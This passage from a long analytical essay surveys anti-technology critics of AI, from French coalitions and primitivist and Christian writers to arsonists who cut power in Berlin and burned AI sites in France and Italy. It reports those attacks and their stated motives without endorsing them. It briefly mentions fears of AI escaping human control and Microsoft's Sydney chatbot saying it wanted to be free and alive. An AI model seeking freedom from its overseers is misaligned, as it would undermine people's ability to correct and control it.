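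Other opponents of technology don't accept that they have to choose between causes. In Terrestres' *Casser leurs machines* (2025), the organisers of an annual weekend of talks and films write that people often present feminism and the criticism of technology as incompatible. Several of the organisers belong to both movements. They refuse smartphones and fight nuclear power and microchips, and some also organise in groups that exclude men. Kaczynski would have predicted that one cause would eventually absorb the other, though a yearly festival strains a coalition less than a revolution would.

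### Hiatus and the coalitions for slowing down

Hiatus breaks the rule of a single objective. It launched just before the Paris summit. In its founding manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde* (2025), it calls itself a coalition of diverse French civil society organisations that intend to resist the "massive and generalised" deployment of AI. It accuses the government of making public policy serve the technology industry, and objects to AI's harm to people and the environment. It planned joint actions over the following months to turn the manifesto into political demands.

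Someone who resists only massive and generalised deployment could accept an AI system that reads X-rays in hospitals, but ATR could not. The complaint about public policy also assumes that a government could serve the public if it stopped serving the industry. Kaczynski's theory nearly rules out such a government.

The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net takes a similar view in *It’s not AI, it’s state-of-the-art exploitation*, which describes generative AI as a new stage in the accumulation of data and wealth by companies such as Google and Amazon. The programme for an evening against AI that Les Soulèvements de la Terre held in Paris on 5 November 2026 reflects the same outlook. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde*, the speakers were to cover mining, speculation, exploited data workers, imperialism and "technofascism". The evening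 opened with a workshop to help people switch from the big technology companies to free, open-source software. ATR would have to regard this as helping people swap one part of the technological system for another.

None of these critics concentrates on extinction. The cover of a French activist brochure, Ricochets' *Synthèse de critiques de l’IA et de son monde Machine*, lists nine concerns, including climate, surveillance and jobs, but not human extinction. French reformers differ from PauseAI more in the harms they focus on than in their tactics. Hiatus wants to limit harms that it believes people are suffering now, while PauseAI wants to prevent extinction.

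In London, campaigners have combined the two. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march in February 2026 past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, which brought PauseAI together with Pull the Plug, another group that campaigns against AI. One speaker told the crowd that they disagreed about a lot and had come because of safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art or human dignity, but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

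By Kaczynski's standards, they had done almost everything wrong by bringing half a dozen causes, welcoming disagreement and uniting around a demand with no defined endpoint. But they could fill a street with people who would never have marched to abolish hospitals, and any government deciding whether to restrain AI companies is more likely to notice them than ATR.

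## Primitivist, Christian and neo-Luddite writers on AI

Some of the fears that brought marchers to London would go away if companies made AI safe and shared the profits fairly, but the worry about human dignity might not. Several writers think AI does its worst harm when it works, by taking over things people ought to do themselves, and they would still think so if engineers proved that no AI could escape control.

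A 2026 essay, Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, distinguishes "technical matters" from AI's threats to "social relations and human patterns of life". It counts as technical the concerns of Anthropic's executives, who were alarmed by what Mythos, then the newest version of their Claude model, could do to computer security, and by the chance that advanced systems would escape human control. The contrast is slightly unfair to the field, since AI companies also study whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. But someone who thinks human patterns of life are the main issue will find most AI safety research irrelevant.

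### Zerzan and life lived through symbols

John Zerzan starts his case with prehistory. In a June column for the Oregon newspaper Eugene Weekly, Zerzan (2022) wrote that humans lived in small bands without war, patriarchy or hierarchy for 99 per cent of their history, and then "took the wrong path". He answers people who say there is no going back by citing the Potawatomi botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer, who told an Oregon audience that people can and must return along ancestral paths. Kimmerer has written admiringly of Native American maize gardens, so she may have meant a less drastic return than he does.

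Zerzan's account of what went wrong centers on symbols, which are things that stand for something else, such as words, numbers and pictures. Someone reading about a deer, for example, sees only marks on a page, unlike a hunter following one. Zerzan has long argued that people lost direct contact with the world as they came to live more through symbols, and that farming and machines separated them from it further.

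Chatbots extend the process because the machine produces the symbols too. Zerzan and Artxmis (2023) wrote that chatbots seem able to replace most human symbolic capacities. They argued that employers had long outsourced jobs to cheaper workers, and now people were outsourcing thinking to something that doesn't think. They asked whether symbolic culture "maybe isn't worth so much if it can be so easily replicated". They partly welcomed the question, noting that "apocalypse" originally meant a revealing and suggesting that AI may reveal how little civilisation was worth.

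That is a poor inference. A forger who imitates a love letter hasn't shown that the original was worthless, because its value depended on who wrote it and why. The inference is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about outsourcing, since handing something worthless to a machine would be no great loss. Zerzan could make a better argument without the claim about replication. He could say that people gave up foraging skills for a life of words and numbers, and that if machines now take over the words and numbers, people will have neither.

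Some of the supporting evidence is imprecise. Zerzan and Artxmis say Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that people would be more machine-like by 2000. Turing actually predicted that by then educated people would talk about machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

The best objection to Zerzan is that he idealizes foragers. In the foraging societies that anthropologists have studied, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and archaeologists in Kenya have found the skeletons of foragers who apparently died in a massacre about 10,000 years ago. Even Kaczynski, who admired foragers, wrote an essay accusing anarcho-primitivists of inventing a paradise. These objections don't refute the more modest claim that foragers had many skills and depended on very few strangers, which may well be true. That claim is enough to make AI look like a loss, but not to show that the loss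 outweighs the benefits of medicine.

Zerzan and Artxmis mention "existential panic" about AI, but they treat it as an understandable reaction to losing ground to machines. They don't assess whether the machines might kill everyone or discuss the people trying to prevent this. Zerzan comes closest to a judgement in *How It Works* (2023), where he writes that the main institutions designed to control nature are producing "the calamity they've claimed to protect us from". A levee can do this by encouraging people to build houses where only a very large flood will reach them. Applying the remark to AI safety is an inference, but he would presumably think that an institute for controlling AI adds to the danger and that its staff are at best deceived.

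Other anarchists are less sure that technology itself is to blame. In Fifth Estate's *Is ChatGPT just a new tech toy or is it Skynet?* (2023), Jess Flarity and Peter Werbe ask whether AI leads straight to a future in which machines eliminate people or make them wholly dependent. They answer "Probably not," then add, "But, just probably." They are more confident that ChatGPT devalues human expression for the sake of capitalist efficiency. They also complain that OpenAI became a for-profit company, sent its most distressing work to places such as Kenya, and trained its programs on the work of artists and writers without regard for them.

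A co-operative that paid its workers and licensed its training data would answer some of those complaints, but it would not satisfy the anarchist ziq. In *Generative AI Isn't Your Friend*, ziq (2026) calls it a cop-out to say that the problem is capitalism and not AI, and thinks people should simply dismantle some things and leave them behind. ziq is arguing against people like the groups in Lille that wanted to seize the data centres and run them democratically.

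### Deep Green Resistance and the cost to the living world

Derrick Jensen, an American environmental writer, worries more about harm to wildlife such as salmon than about symbols. He helped to found Deep Green Resistance (DGR), which grew out of a 2011 book of the same name and wants to end industrial civilisation because it believes industry is killing the planet. On this view, machines do harm mostly through the mines, factories and power stations needed to make and run them, so the objection to a chatbot is much the same as the objection to a car.

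Max Wilbert, who wrote the book *Bright Green Lies* with Jensen and Lierre Keith, has applied this way of thinking to AI. In a January newsletter, *The Empire and The Resistance*, Wilbert (2026) drew attention to data centres in eastern Oregon that use water from aquifers already polluted by industrial farms. Cooling evaporates some of the water and leaves the pollutants behind. If a data centre evaporates half of the water it takes in, the pollutants in the remaining water are twice as concentrated. Wilbert writes that people are getting sick, and quotes reporting that links the area's water pollution to cancer and miscarriages.

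Wilbert doesn't accept the reformer's proposal to run data centres on solar power. He recommends an essay arguing that demand for electricity is a political choice and that solar panels also do harm, for example when factories burn coal to make them and builders clear deserts to install them. He also shares a report that power lines ostensibly built for green energy in western Nevada are supplying data centres and raising household bills. In Green Social Thought, the writer Katie Singer similarly argues that every use of AI engages a "global super-factory" that includes mines, assembly plants and container ships.

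CounterVortex's *AI*, an ecological case for abolishing the technology, cites a projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, nearly triple the combined use of Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. The website attributes all of this to AI, but the projection covers every kind of data centre, including those that stream films and process bank payments. A newer forecast from the International Energy Agency puts the 2030 total at 1,000 terawatt-hours, about double the 2025 level, and attributes roughly three-quarters of the increase to AI (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

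Even the higher figure would be only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. That is a serious objection to anyone who opposes AI mainly for its energy use while accepting steel and aviation. The objection doesn't apply to DGR, which opposes those too, but because the share is so small, DGR has less reason than Zerzan to single out AI.

A bigger problem for DGR is what would happen if it succeeded. Eight billion people without fertiliser, tractors or refrigerated transport would clear forests to plant food, burn the wood to keep warm and eat whatever animals they could catch. The living world might well fare worse in the first decades after such a collapse than in the last decades before it. DGR has to bet that the living world would recover afterwards, and that the damage from continued industry would be permanent.

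People who oppose AI on ecological grounds have made some use of safety warnings. Elsewhere on its site, CounterVortex follows an argument about water with the claim that "respected voices" in the industry think AI may well turn on its creators. CounterVortex cites these insiders as experts but does not want to help them make AI acceptable, and it objects to a report on data centres for ending with a plan for a "responsible" industry. *The messy landscape*, a blog post by an environmental activist, considers what environmentalists should do when AI campaigners ask for help. The activist expects more invitations to protest about risks supposedly "worse than climate change", but suspects that the biggest risks may come from the ways people already use AI, including war and surveillance.

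Wilbert finds hope in the public's reaction to AI. He writes that low-quality AI content is turning people who used to enjoy the internet into Luddites who would gladly see it all "burn to the ground", and quotes another writer, Kollibri terre Sonnenblume, who reports never having seen a new technology meet this much resistance. Wilbert is probably too optimistic. More than a billion people use AI, presumably including many who complain about it, and people can dislike fake videos without wanting to give up other modern technology, such as refrigerators. If he is right, though, making AI more truthful and less annoying would reduce the number of people who join his cause.

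AI might also end industrial civilisation by killing everyone, but he would not welcome that. In the same newsletter, he rejects the idea that humans are inherently destructive, which he says is common among some eco-radicals.

### Skrbina on what nobody can foresee

David Skrbina, an American philosopher, wrote the introduction to Kaczynski's first book, *Technological Slavery*, and exchanged letters with him. *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, as the introduction is titled (Skrbina, 2010), appeared twelve years before ChatGPT, so its implications for chatbots have to be inferred. Two of its arguments apply to them.

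One argument is that human bodies and minds evolved for a life with simple tools. Skrbina dates the human lineage to two million years ago, and people have farmed or lived in settlements for only the last 10,000 years, or 0.5 per cent of that time. He compares humanity to a 50-year-old hunter-gatherer, for whom 0.5 per cent of a lifetime is three months. Suppose this man spent a month on a farm, a month in a village and a month touring cities, saw jet aircraft and nuclear reactors on the last day, and was then left in a suburb with a suit and a few dollars. Skrbina thinks humanity is no better prepared for modern life than this man would be. On this scale, the time since ChatGPT's release is a little under an hour.

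But a species doesn't learn the way one man does. If the hunter-gatherer had a daughter who grew up in the suburb, she would find it as normal as her neighbours did. Skrbina anticipates this objection and replies that people only think they have adapted, while their "ancient hunter-gatherer selves" struggle on inside. That is sometimes plausible. Obesity, for example, is common partly because people evolved to like sugar when it was scarce. But nobody evolved to read, and most people do it happily. We can't tell in advance from Skrbina's argument whether AI is more like sugar or more like reading. A chatbot that flatters lonely people all day might be like sugar, and a patient AI tutor might not. It is easy to guess wrong, as Skrbina did when he listed brain cancer from mobile phones among the harms, which later research has mostly failed to confirm.

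Skrbina also argues that inventors cannot foresee all the harm their technologies will cause. Henry Ford could not have anticipated suburban sprawl, wars over oil or global warming, and the inventors of aerosol propellants could not have known that the propellants would damage the ozone layer. Skrbina calls such unforeseen harms "an unavoidable aspect of advanced technology" rather than oversights, and says the risk grows with a technology's power.

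This is a difficulty for AI safety because researchers can only test a model for dangers that someone has thought of. Ford's engineers could have tested brakes for decades without learning that cars would lead to the growth of suburbs. People may be able to correct mistakes later, as governments did with the propellants, but with AI this depends on whether they can still withdraw a system by the time they notice the problem. Technologies can also have unforeseen benefits, as electricity did.

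Skrbina says technology's pains might be acceptable if people could predict and manage them, if they fell fairly on everyone, and if the gains truly improved human life. He agrees with Kaczynski that none of these conditions is met. AI safety researchers work on the first, and people who want to tax AI companies and share the proceeds address the second. Neither group has much to say about the third, so Skrbina could still oppose AI even if both succeeded.

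### Kingsnorth and the frightened developers

Paul Kingsnorth is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who lives in Ireland and belongs to the Orthodox Church. Years before he wrote about chatbots, he admitted in an essay that he found Kaczynski's arguments convincing and that this worried him, but his own answer to AI is religious.

In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, an American news site, Kingsnorth asks what force lies behind the internet. He begins with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's 1964 argument that each technology extends some human capacity, as a club extends the fist, a wheel the legs, and electronic media the nervous system and eventually consciousness. Kingsnorth then asks why people keep building something they fear. The journalist Ezra Klein had put that question to AI developers and reported that many felt a responsibility to "usher this new form of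 intelligence into the world", which leads Kingsnorth to ask who or what they are ushering in.

Kingsnorth suggests that AI may be a spirit. He borrows the figure of Ahriman from the Austrian occultist Rudolf Steiner, who in 1919 described a cold, calculating being that would one day take physical form. Kingsnorth says he doesn't accept Steiner's theology but finds the picture apt. The internet would be this being's nervous system, and people would be building its mind by putting their thoughts online. He also notes that some technologists speak openly of building God. Ray Kurzweil, for example, answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

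Much of Kingsnorth's argument rests on the verb "usher", which was Klein's word, not the developers'. Later in the essay, Kingsnorth repeats the phrase with "consciousness" in place of "intelligence", which makes AI sound much more like a spirit. His other main evidence is a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a journalist that it wanted to be free and alive. The journalist had asked what it would do if it had no rules. Human writing is full of stories about machines that long for freedom, so a program trained on it can give that answer without a demon's involvement.

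A reader who doesn't believe in the demon can still accept part of Kingsnorth's argument, that technology is never neutral and every device "wants something from you". In secular terms, a company designed the device to hold its user's attention or collect their data, so it is sensible to ask whom the device serves before using it. But a secular reader then has to accept that some devices might serve their users.

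Kingsnorth's most concrete evidence comes from people in AI. He mentions the 2023 public letter calling for a moratorium on AI development, which had more than 12,000 signatures. He also writes that over half of those developing AI systems see at least a 10 per cent chance that these will lead to human extinction. He took that figure from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, and it appears to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey went to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, not all of whom build AI systems. Fewer than 200 answered the question, which also covered permanent loss of human power short of extinction. The result is still striking, but the survey was not a poll of the people making decisions about AI.

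Kingsnorth uses AI developers mainly as witnesses. People are inclined to believe developers who say their own product might kill everyone, because they appear to be speaking against their interest. But the developers fear losing control of a machine, while Kingsnorth fears that the machine is replacing humanity and God, so their warnings aren't evidence for his view.

They are not his allies in practice. He doesn't criticise the demand for a moratorium, but he writes that it didn't happen "and it never will", and he proposes spiritual discipline instead of a campaign.

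He partly condemns developers when he remarks that many of them seem frightened "even as they make it happen". This is unfair to anyone who joined an AI company to make its models less dangerous, a possibility he doesn't discuss. But if something is using the developers to enter the world, they are closer to dupes than to villains, and so is everyone else. "Nobody has to even know," he writes of the people whose thoughts feed the machine. He includes himself among them because he is writing on the internet.

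His 2025 book, *Against the Machine*, repeats the passage about frightened developers. CPYU's *The Dangers of AI* (2026), a notice from an American Christian ministry that advises parents, quotes the passage and the survey figure, and calls the book a wake-up call. It then tells readers to "tread carefully and with wisdom into new technologies", advice that AI safety researchers could also give.

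### Giving it up

Kingsnorth recommends ascesis, the Christian practice of self-denial. In its mild form, each person chooses limits and keeps to them. Kingsnorth himself has a basic phone instead of a smartphone, refuses to scan QR codes and turns off his computer at weekends. He doubts that this is enough if people really are helping to build their own replacements, and for that case he describes a stricter form, in which they take a hammer to their smartphones, sell their laptops and join with others to live offline.

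Some much younger people have adopted similar habits without the theology. In 2021, Brooklyn teenager Logan Lane started the Luddite Club, whose members exchanged their smartphones for flip phones and met on Sundays in Prospect Park to read and draw. Harvard student Gabriela Nguyen founded Appstinence, which helps people leave social media in stages. In October 2025, young campaigners held a "Delete Day" in a Manhattan park, where people removed apps from their phones together. These efforts began with phones and social media, but refusing to use a chatbot is a small further step for someone who has already given up scrolling.

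People who abstain from a technology want a better life, and can tell within weeks whether they are sleeping better or reading more. Revolutionaries want to take the technology away from everybody, so they fail if it survives anywhere that matters. Abstainers needn't believe that technology forms a single system or have any opinion about AI alignment, and their flip phones use the same masts and factories as everyone else's. Kaczynski thought that people who live simply by society's permission are still under its control, but a teenager who has stopped checking her phone 200 times a day may reasonably feel freer.

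Her difficulty is that other people's choices affect hers. Kingsnorth complains that it gets harder every day to bank, park or go to the library without a machine. In 1993, when Fifth Estate reluctantly acquired its first computer, it wrote that capitalism endlessly creates "what immediately becomes a necessity". If most patients switch to an AI doctor, people who want to keep refusing AI will have to ask for political reform, such as a legal right to deal with a person.

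One way around this is to refuse a technology as a group. In *The Amish approach to AI*, Zuckerman (2024) calls for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what people want these technologies to do and whether the changes would do more good than harm. Amish communities make these decisions together, and many have allowed a shared telephone in a shed but not one in the house, where it would interrupt family life. Deciding together is much easier for a church whose members know each other than for a country, but a school or a profession could do it.

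Most people who now call themselves Luddites do not want to abolish the whole technological system. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that the original Luddites objected to who controlled the new machines and who profited from them, which suggests that AI would be acceptable on better terms. The philosopher Robert Hanna (2026) goes further in *Why Read Digital Technology for Humans*. He sets out a "dignitarian neo-Luddism" that begins with social criticism and logging off, moves on to civil disobedience, and ends with people developing their own innate capacities, but he targets only digital technology.

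Refusal may also be the easiest common ground between these writers and people inside the AI industry. *Why refusing AI is a fight for the soul*, a Rest of World interview with the geographer Thomas Dekeyser about his history of people who rejected machines, places a recent wave of resignations at leading AI companies alongside the opposition to data centres. Some of those people resigned over safety. These writers ask everyone to refuse AI, which a researcher does by resigning but not by staying to fix the model.

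### An AI that is safe, cheap and helpful

Suppose a company builds an AI that never deceives anyone, costs almost nothing and gives excellent advice, and within ten years most people can't imagine managing without it. Many AI safety researchers would consider this close to success.

Zerzan would object more strongly to a more capable AI than he does to ChatGPT, because it would take over more of people's lives. In a July column, Zerzan (2022) discussed the technologist Jaron Lanier, who wants to reform social media because "we can't afford to ditch it". Zerzan hopes the digital world will collapse, as the Machine does in E. M. Forster's story about people who live underground and rely on it for everything. He treats people's dependence on a technology as a reason to get rid of it. That is hard to defend as a general rule, since many people with diabetes depend on insulin to live.

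Wilbert and DGR would also object, because the AI would still need mines and power stations, and its low price would increase the harm by leading people to use more of it. They would not object to dependence itself, since they want people to depend on rivers and forests. Someone could reply that such an AI might save more energy than it used, for example by designing better buildings. They would probably answer that an industrial society uses the energy it saves to expand industry, which has often been true.

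Skrbina's position is weaker here than the others' because his argument from foresight no longer applies if we assume the AI is safe, although he would say that nobody could ever be justified in assuming that. He would have to rely on his claim that people can't live well so far from the conditions they evolved in, or on the value he and Kaczynski both place on human dignity and autonomy.

Kingsnorth would ask whom an AI ultimately serves. If it served the company, or the Machine itself, he would think its kindness only made it easier to worship. It's hard to see what the engineers could do to change his mind, because he fears their success.

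All of these writers except perhaps Wilbert assume that there is a human way of living that AI could spoil. The critic Mullally, as summarised by the blog (Roughly) Daily, objects that wholesale rejection of technology depends on a romantic idea of pure humanity corrupted by machines. He traces this idea to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler that treated humans and machines as rivals for supremacy. This is a fair criticism of Zerzan and of Skrbina's idea of a locked-in hunter-gatherer. But someone can think it bad for people to stop reasoning for themselves without believing that human nature is fixed or pure.

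The academic Duncan Reyburn takes roughly that position. In *Against sloppification*, he accepts that AI in hearing aids helps people hear far better, but he opposes AI in education and in any meaningful work the mind can do. He compares handing over such work to having a machine do one's lovemaking. He would presumably let the safe, cheap AI run the hearing aid and keep it out of the classroom. The hard cases would be in between, such as a letter of condolence from someone who writes badly.

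The young neo-Luddites would mostly decline to use AI. Whether they objected to other people using it would probably depend on whether schools, banks and doctors still let them refuse it.

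## Sabotage and violence: what attackers say about AI and whom they target

Unlike people who simply give up smartphones and chatbots themselves, a few militants have tried to take technology away from others, at least for a while and usually by arson. Some publish a statement afterwards explaining what they attacked and why. These statements should be read with caution, because anyone can post one under a group's name, and the writers may choose reasons that will impress sympathisers. They are still the best evidence of what violent opponents of technology think is wrong with AI.

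### Infrastructure and people

In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano finds that some attackers choose infrastructure because they believe the technological system depends on certain facilities and would fail if enough of them stopped working. Closing enough data centres, for example, would reduce the AI available to police forces and armies. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano adds that militants change their minds about which facilities matter most as technology develops, and that AI's growing importance explains much of the recent hostility to data centres.

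Other attackers target people who represent technology, such as scientists or chief executives, and hope that others will copy the attack. Anarchists have called this "propaganda of the deed" since the 19th century. The man accused of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026 allegedly gave a similar reason.

The difference matters for AI safety researchers. A saboteur can cut off a data centre without knowing who uses it or whether they are building a model or testing one, but an attacker who wants a symbol has to choose a person and have some idea of what that person stands for.

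Many attacks have mixed aims. In spring 2025, anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities, including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. Burning a showroom hurts Elon Musk's interests but does nothing to bring down the technological system. Later that spring, about 160,000 homes lost power during the Cannes film festival, and those who claimed responsibility said they had targeted both the festival and important technology factories nearby.

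### The Adlershof technology park

On 9 September 2025, an arson attack on the power supply of the Adlershof technology park in Berlin temporarily cut power to around 50,000 households and businesses in the area. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports damage of up to €70 million.

More than 1,300 companies and research institutes work in the park, in fields that include robotics, biotechnology, aerospace, weapons and AI. L'Indipendente's *A Berlino il sabotaggio del complesso militare ha causato un grande blackout* (2025) quotes a letter signed "Some anarchists", who wrote that every business model in the park helps to stabilise the system and is partly a product of military interests. They concluded that all the companies and institutes were targets.

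Under this doctrine, nobody has to show that a particular company does harm. An AI company in the park was a target for the same reason as a biotechnology company. The text also dismisses the companies' talk of innovation, sustainability and progress as a ploy to distract people from what the companies really make.

The attackers asked residents for indulgence, said they had not meant to affect them, and called the harm justifiable collateral damage. But most of the people affected were residents. Even if every organisation in the park lost power, they would have been less than 3 per cent of the households and businesses affected. IGAFA (2025), an association of research institutes in Adlershof, condemned the attack and noted that nursing homes and schools had also lost power.

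### The January blackout

On 3 January 2026, arsonists cut off the electricity in south-west Berlin. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2026), the power cut affected about 45,000 households, or 100,000 people, and more than 2,200 businesses, including 74 care homes. Engineers completed a temporary repair on 7 January. It was Berlin's longest power cut since 1945.

An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility, and the authorities consider its statement genuine. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks by the network since 2011. The best known stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days in 2024. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

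This time the group named AI, blaming it and data centres for energy demand that was "devouring the Earth's crust and our lives", in a passage quoted in BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026). But the group said its main target was the fossil fuel economy, and the attack cut power to about twenty homes for every business. The German broadcaster DW reported that the group hadn't intended widespread blackouts, and that experts thought patients could have died in hospitals that lost power.

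On 8 January, the group said it regretted the effect on ordinary Berliners. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the group would have chosen a warmer time of year if it had known the full consequences. Lubrano thinks attacks on infrastructure are meant to hasten the end of technological civilisation. That regret is hard to reconcile with this aim, because an anti-tech revolution would leave people without electric heating every winter. The group had also written that its action would send a signal. The attack looks more like a very dangerous protest than a serious attempt to bring down the technological system.

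Some militants thought it had gone too far. In a third statement, people claiming to have founded the network in 2011 said they had targeted German military deployments and arms exports, never basic services or people's everyday lives. Nobody has been able to verify who they are. If they are telling the truth, the network's name has passed from opponents of war who attacked a railway to people who object much more broadly to energy and digital technology.

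### Investigations and later attacks

The Berlin investigations have been slow. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism case within days of the January attack, according to DW, but Mandurino reported only in July that the police had identified suspects. In the Adlershof case, the police searched 17 homes and other premises in March 2026 and are investigating four people aged 28 to 36 for sabotage against the constitutional order. ntv's *Berliner Stromausfall-Verdächtige wehren sich gegen Razzia* (2026) also reports that the suspects have gone to court to stop the police from examining seized devices. *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open a year after the attack.

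Attacks on the German grid have continued, though AI is not always the motive. Connor (2026), in *Germany*, reports that police arrested a 48-year-old man in September over a series of attacks in three states, apparently part of a campaign against fossil fuels. In October, a fire cut power to 19 businesses in a commercial park in Berlin's Marzahn district. A previously unknown group, the "Children of Wrath", claimed responsibility and said it was targeting three companies that make products with both civilian and military uses. Steinmüller (2026), in *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin*, quotes the group as wanting to interrupt "capitalist exploitation".

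"Interrupt" suggests a more limited aim than the collapse the attackers are supposed to want. Emergency generators had restored power to the businesses by nine that morning.

German security authorities nevertheless think that left-wing extremists and foreign actors are increasingly interested in data centres and AI infrastructure, according to *Bericht* (2026), a June news item. A saboteur working for a foreign state may want to disable a rival's computers without holding any particular view of technology.

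### France and Italy

The clearest attack on AI itself took place in November 2025 in Meudon, near Paris. An insurrectionary anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre owned by the American company Equinix. Equinix had designed the site to supply the electricity and cooling that AI training needs.

The attackers accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. According to Lubrano, they based this on the assertion that the company works with the military industry behind AI surveillance and weapons used in Gaza and at borders. Equinix mainly rents out space and power for other companies' computers, so the accusation is about its customers. The attackers would probably say that this makes no difference, just as the Adlershof letter held every tenant responsible for what the park as a whole did.

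On 7 April 2026, one anarchist cell attacked the site of a new technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and another attacked electrical facilities near Bourges in central France that supply arms factories. Both denounced the links between technology, research and war. Their complaint would apply to any military technology, from explosives to AI used in weapons.

The Pisa attack had an academic target. The attackers damaged a building site and hurt no one, but they attacked it because of the research that people would do there. By the same reasoning, a university laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour could become a target just by accepting money from a defence ministry.

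French anarchists used similar reasoning before chatbots became popular. In Grenoble in 2022, they cut power to thousands of people to target two companies, one making microelectronic components and the other semiconductors. The attackers blamed the companies for contributing to systems of enslavement and policing. Chips are used in nearly all modern technology, including AI, so militants could move from attacking chip makers to attacking data centres with little change in their views.

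### The arrest in Rome

Italian police arrested an anarcho-primitivist in Rome on 3 April 2026, before any attack took place. He allegedly took inspiration from Kaczynski and used his Instagram account, Nature_Pilled, to promote violence and encourage attacks on major institutions.

His reported aim was to destroy modern technological society, which is much closer to an anti-tech revolution than anything in the Vulkangruppe's apology. AI would be only one of the many technologies covered by that aim. The reported allegations don't include any particular view of AI or of the people who try to make it safe.

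The account's large following is a poor measure of support for violence, because people follow accounts about nature for many reasons and doing so takes little effort.

### What AI means in these statements

The Vulkangruppe gave the fullest explanation of its objections to AI. It started with energy, calling Germany's "energy transition" a smokescreen because, it said, the authorities just want more energy, whether sustainable or not. Replacing coal with wind would therefore not satisfy the group, though it would remove much of the climate harm the group complained about.

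The group also objected that ordinary people have no say in how Berlin develops, and that planners see them only as high or low earners. As Computer Weekly summarises the argument, AI and other digital infrastructure would give high earners a "smart and beautiful" city and low earners more repression. People would also do much of the surveillance themselves by carrying smartphones, and anyone who refused would be increasingly shut out of ordinary life. Kingsnorth makes a similar complaint about banks and car parks.

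Some of these complaints are reasonable. Cities install digital systems without asking residents, and it is harder to get by without a smartphone. But a legal right to pay in cash would address one complaint, and a public vote on new cameras might address another. The group doesn't explain why a power cut would help people without smartphones more than either of those measures.

AI is only one of the group's targets. Its call for more sabotage included data centres and the chip industry, but also car makers, airlines, yachts and golf courses, which suggests that machine intelligence is not its main concern. This breadth is typical of "Switch-Off", a German campaign that Jugl-Kuntzsch's *Switch-Off* describes as a broad common framework for radical and extremist action against capitalism and environmental destruction. The Vulkangruppe's statement repeats the words "switch off" several times.

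At Meudon, the complaint was about surveillance and war. Lubrano also connects AI to the sabotage of French railways during the 2024 Olympics, which affected around 800,000 passengers. The people who claimed responsibility called the games a "testing ground" for mass policing, and Lubrano suggests they may have had AI surveillance in mind. That is plausible, because France had legalised algorithmic video surveillance for the games, but they did not give this as their reason.

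All these objections concern AI that does what its owners want. For example, the attackers would find a camera system more threatening if it never mistook one face for another.

### Superintelligence is missing

The Vulkangruppe's January statement never mentions superintelligence or AI safety. The reported reasons for the attacks at Meudon, Pisa and Bourges don't include a fear that AI might escape human control either.

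HSToday reports that the spread of AI has brought a tone of apocalyptic alarm to some insurrectionary anarchist publications, and that this inspired an arson attack on a Berlin microchip factory in June 2025. Such an apocalypse could be a permanent police state or a ruined climate, neither of which requires a machine with aims of its own.

The two fears may also conflict. The Vulkangruppe thinks that a rich minority is using AI to control everyone else. If that minority were about to lose control of its machines, there would be less reason to fear its rule and more reason to fear the machines themselves. Some anarchists could combine the two ideas, since they believe that even the elite serves a technological system that has outgrown human control. But a writer who wants readers to be angry with billionaires has little reason to describe them as victims too.

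AI safety researchers' warnings about extinction therefore probably did not inspire these attacks. If the attackers had found those warnings useful, they would presumably have quoted them, as Anti-Tech Resistance did in Rennes. Success in AI safety would not satisfy the attackers, because a pause on training more powerful models would leave today's surveillance systems and weapons in use, and the data centres would still consume electricity.

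As with Anti-Tech Resistance's press releases, the silence is much weaker evidence of what the authors think about safety researchers. The authors may despise these researchers or may never have heard of them.

### Eco-extremists and ecofascists

The Mexican eco-extremist group Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began in 2011 with a series of bombs aimed at nanotechnology researchers. Lubrano also attributes to it the killing of a scientist in Mexico that year and a bomb sent in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, who headed the Chilean mining company Codelco. The group's early attacks are the nearest thing to a precedent for attacks on AI researchers, because nanotechnology was then the new field whose dangers people debated.

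Under its later doctrine that nobody is innocent, a safety researcher would be no guiltier than a bus driver, and no safer.

Ecofascists have so far said little about AI when explaining their killings. The men who attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego in 2026 took inspiration from Kaczynski, according to HSToday, and their manifesto reportedly mentions "AI slop", an insult that many nonviolent people also use for low-quality material made with AI. The phrase is a complaint about AI's effect on culture and doesn't explain why the men attacked a mosque. Their choice of Muslims as victims, which they shared with the Christchurch attacker, is a better place to start looking for their motive.

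### Whether attackers have targeted safety researchers

No anti-technology group is known to have attacked or publicly threatened someone for working on AI safety. None of the victims Lubrano lists was a safety researcher, and the reported claims discussed here don't name any.

That evidence has gaps. Lubrano says that researchers have faced threats and remain at risk of further attacks, but he doesn't say how many of them, if any, worked on safety. He also points out that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often file them under other causes. A threatening email to a little-known academic would probably not be recorded in any database.

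Attackers have come fairly close to harming people who work on AI safety. Lubrano mentions bombs aimed at research institutes in robotics, nanotechnology and AI. An AI institute may employ safety researchers, and one of them might open the post. But that person would have been attacked for working at an AI institute, not for their views on alignment.

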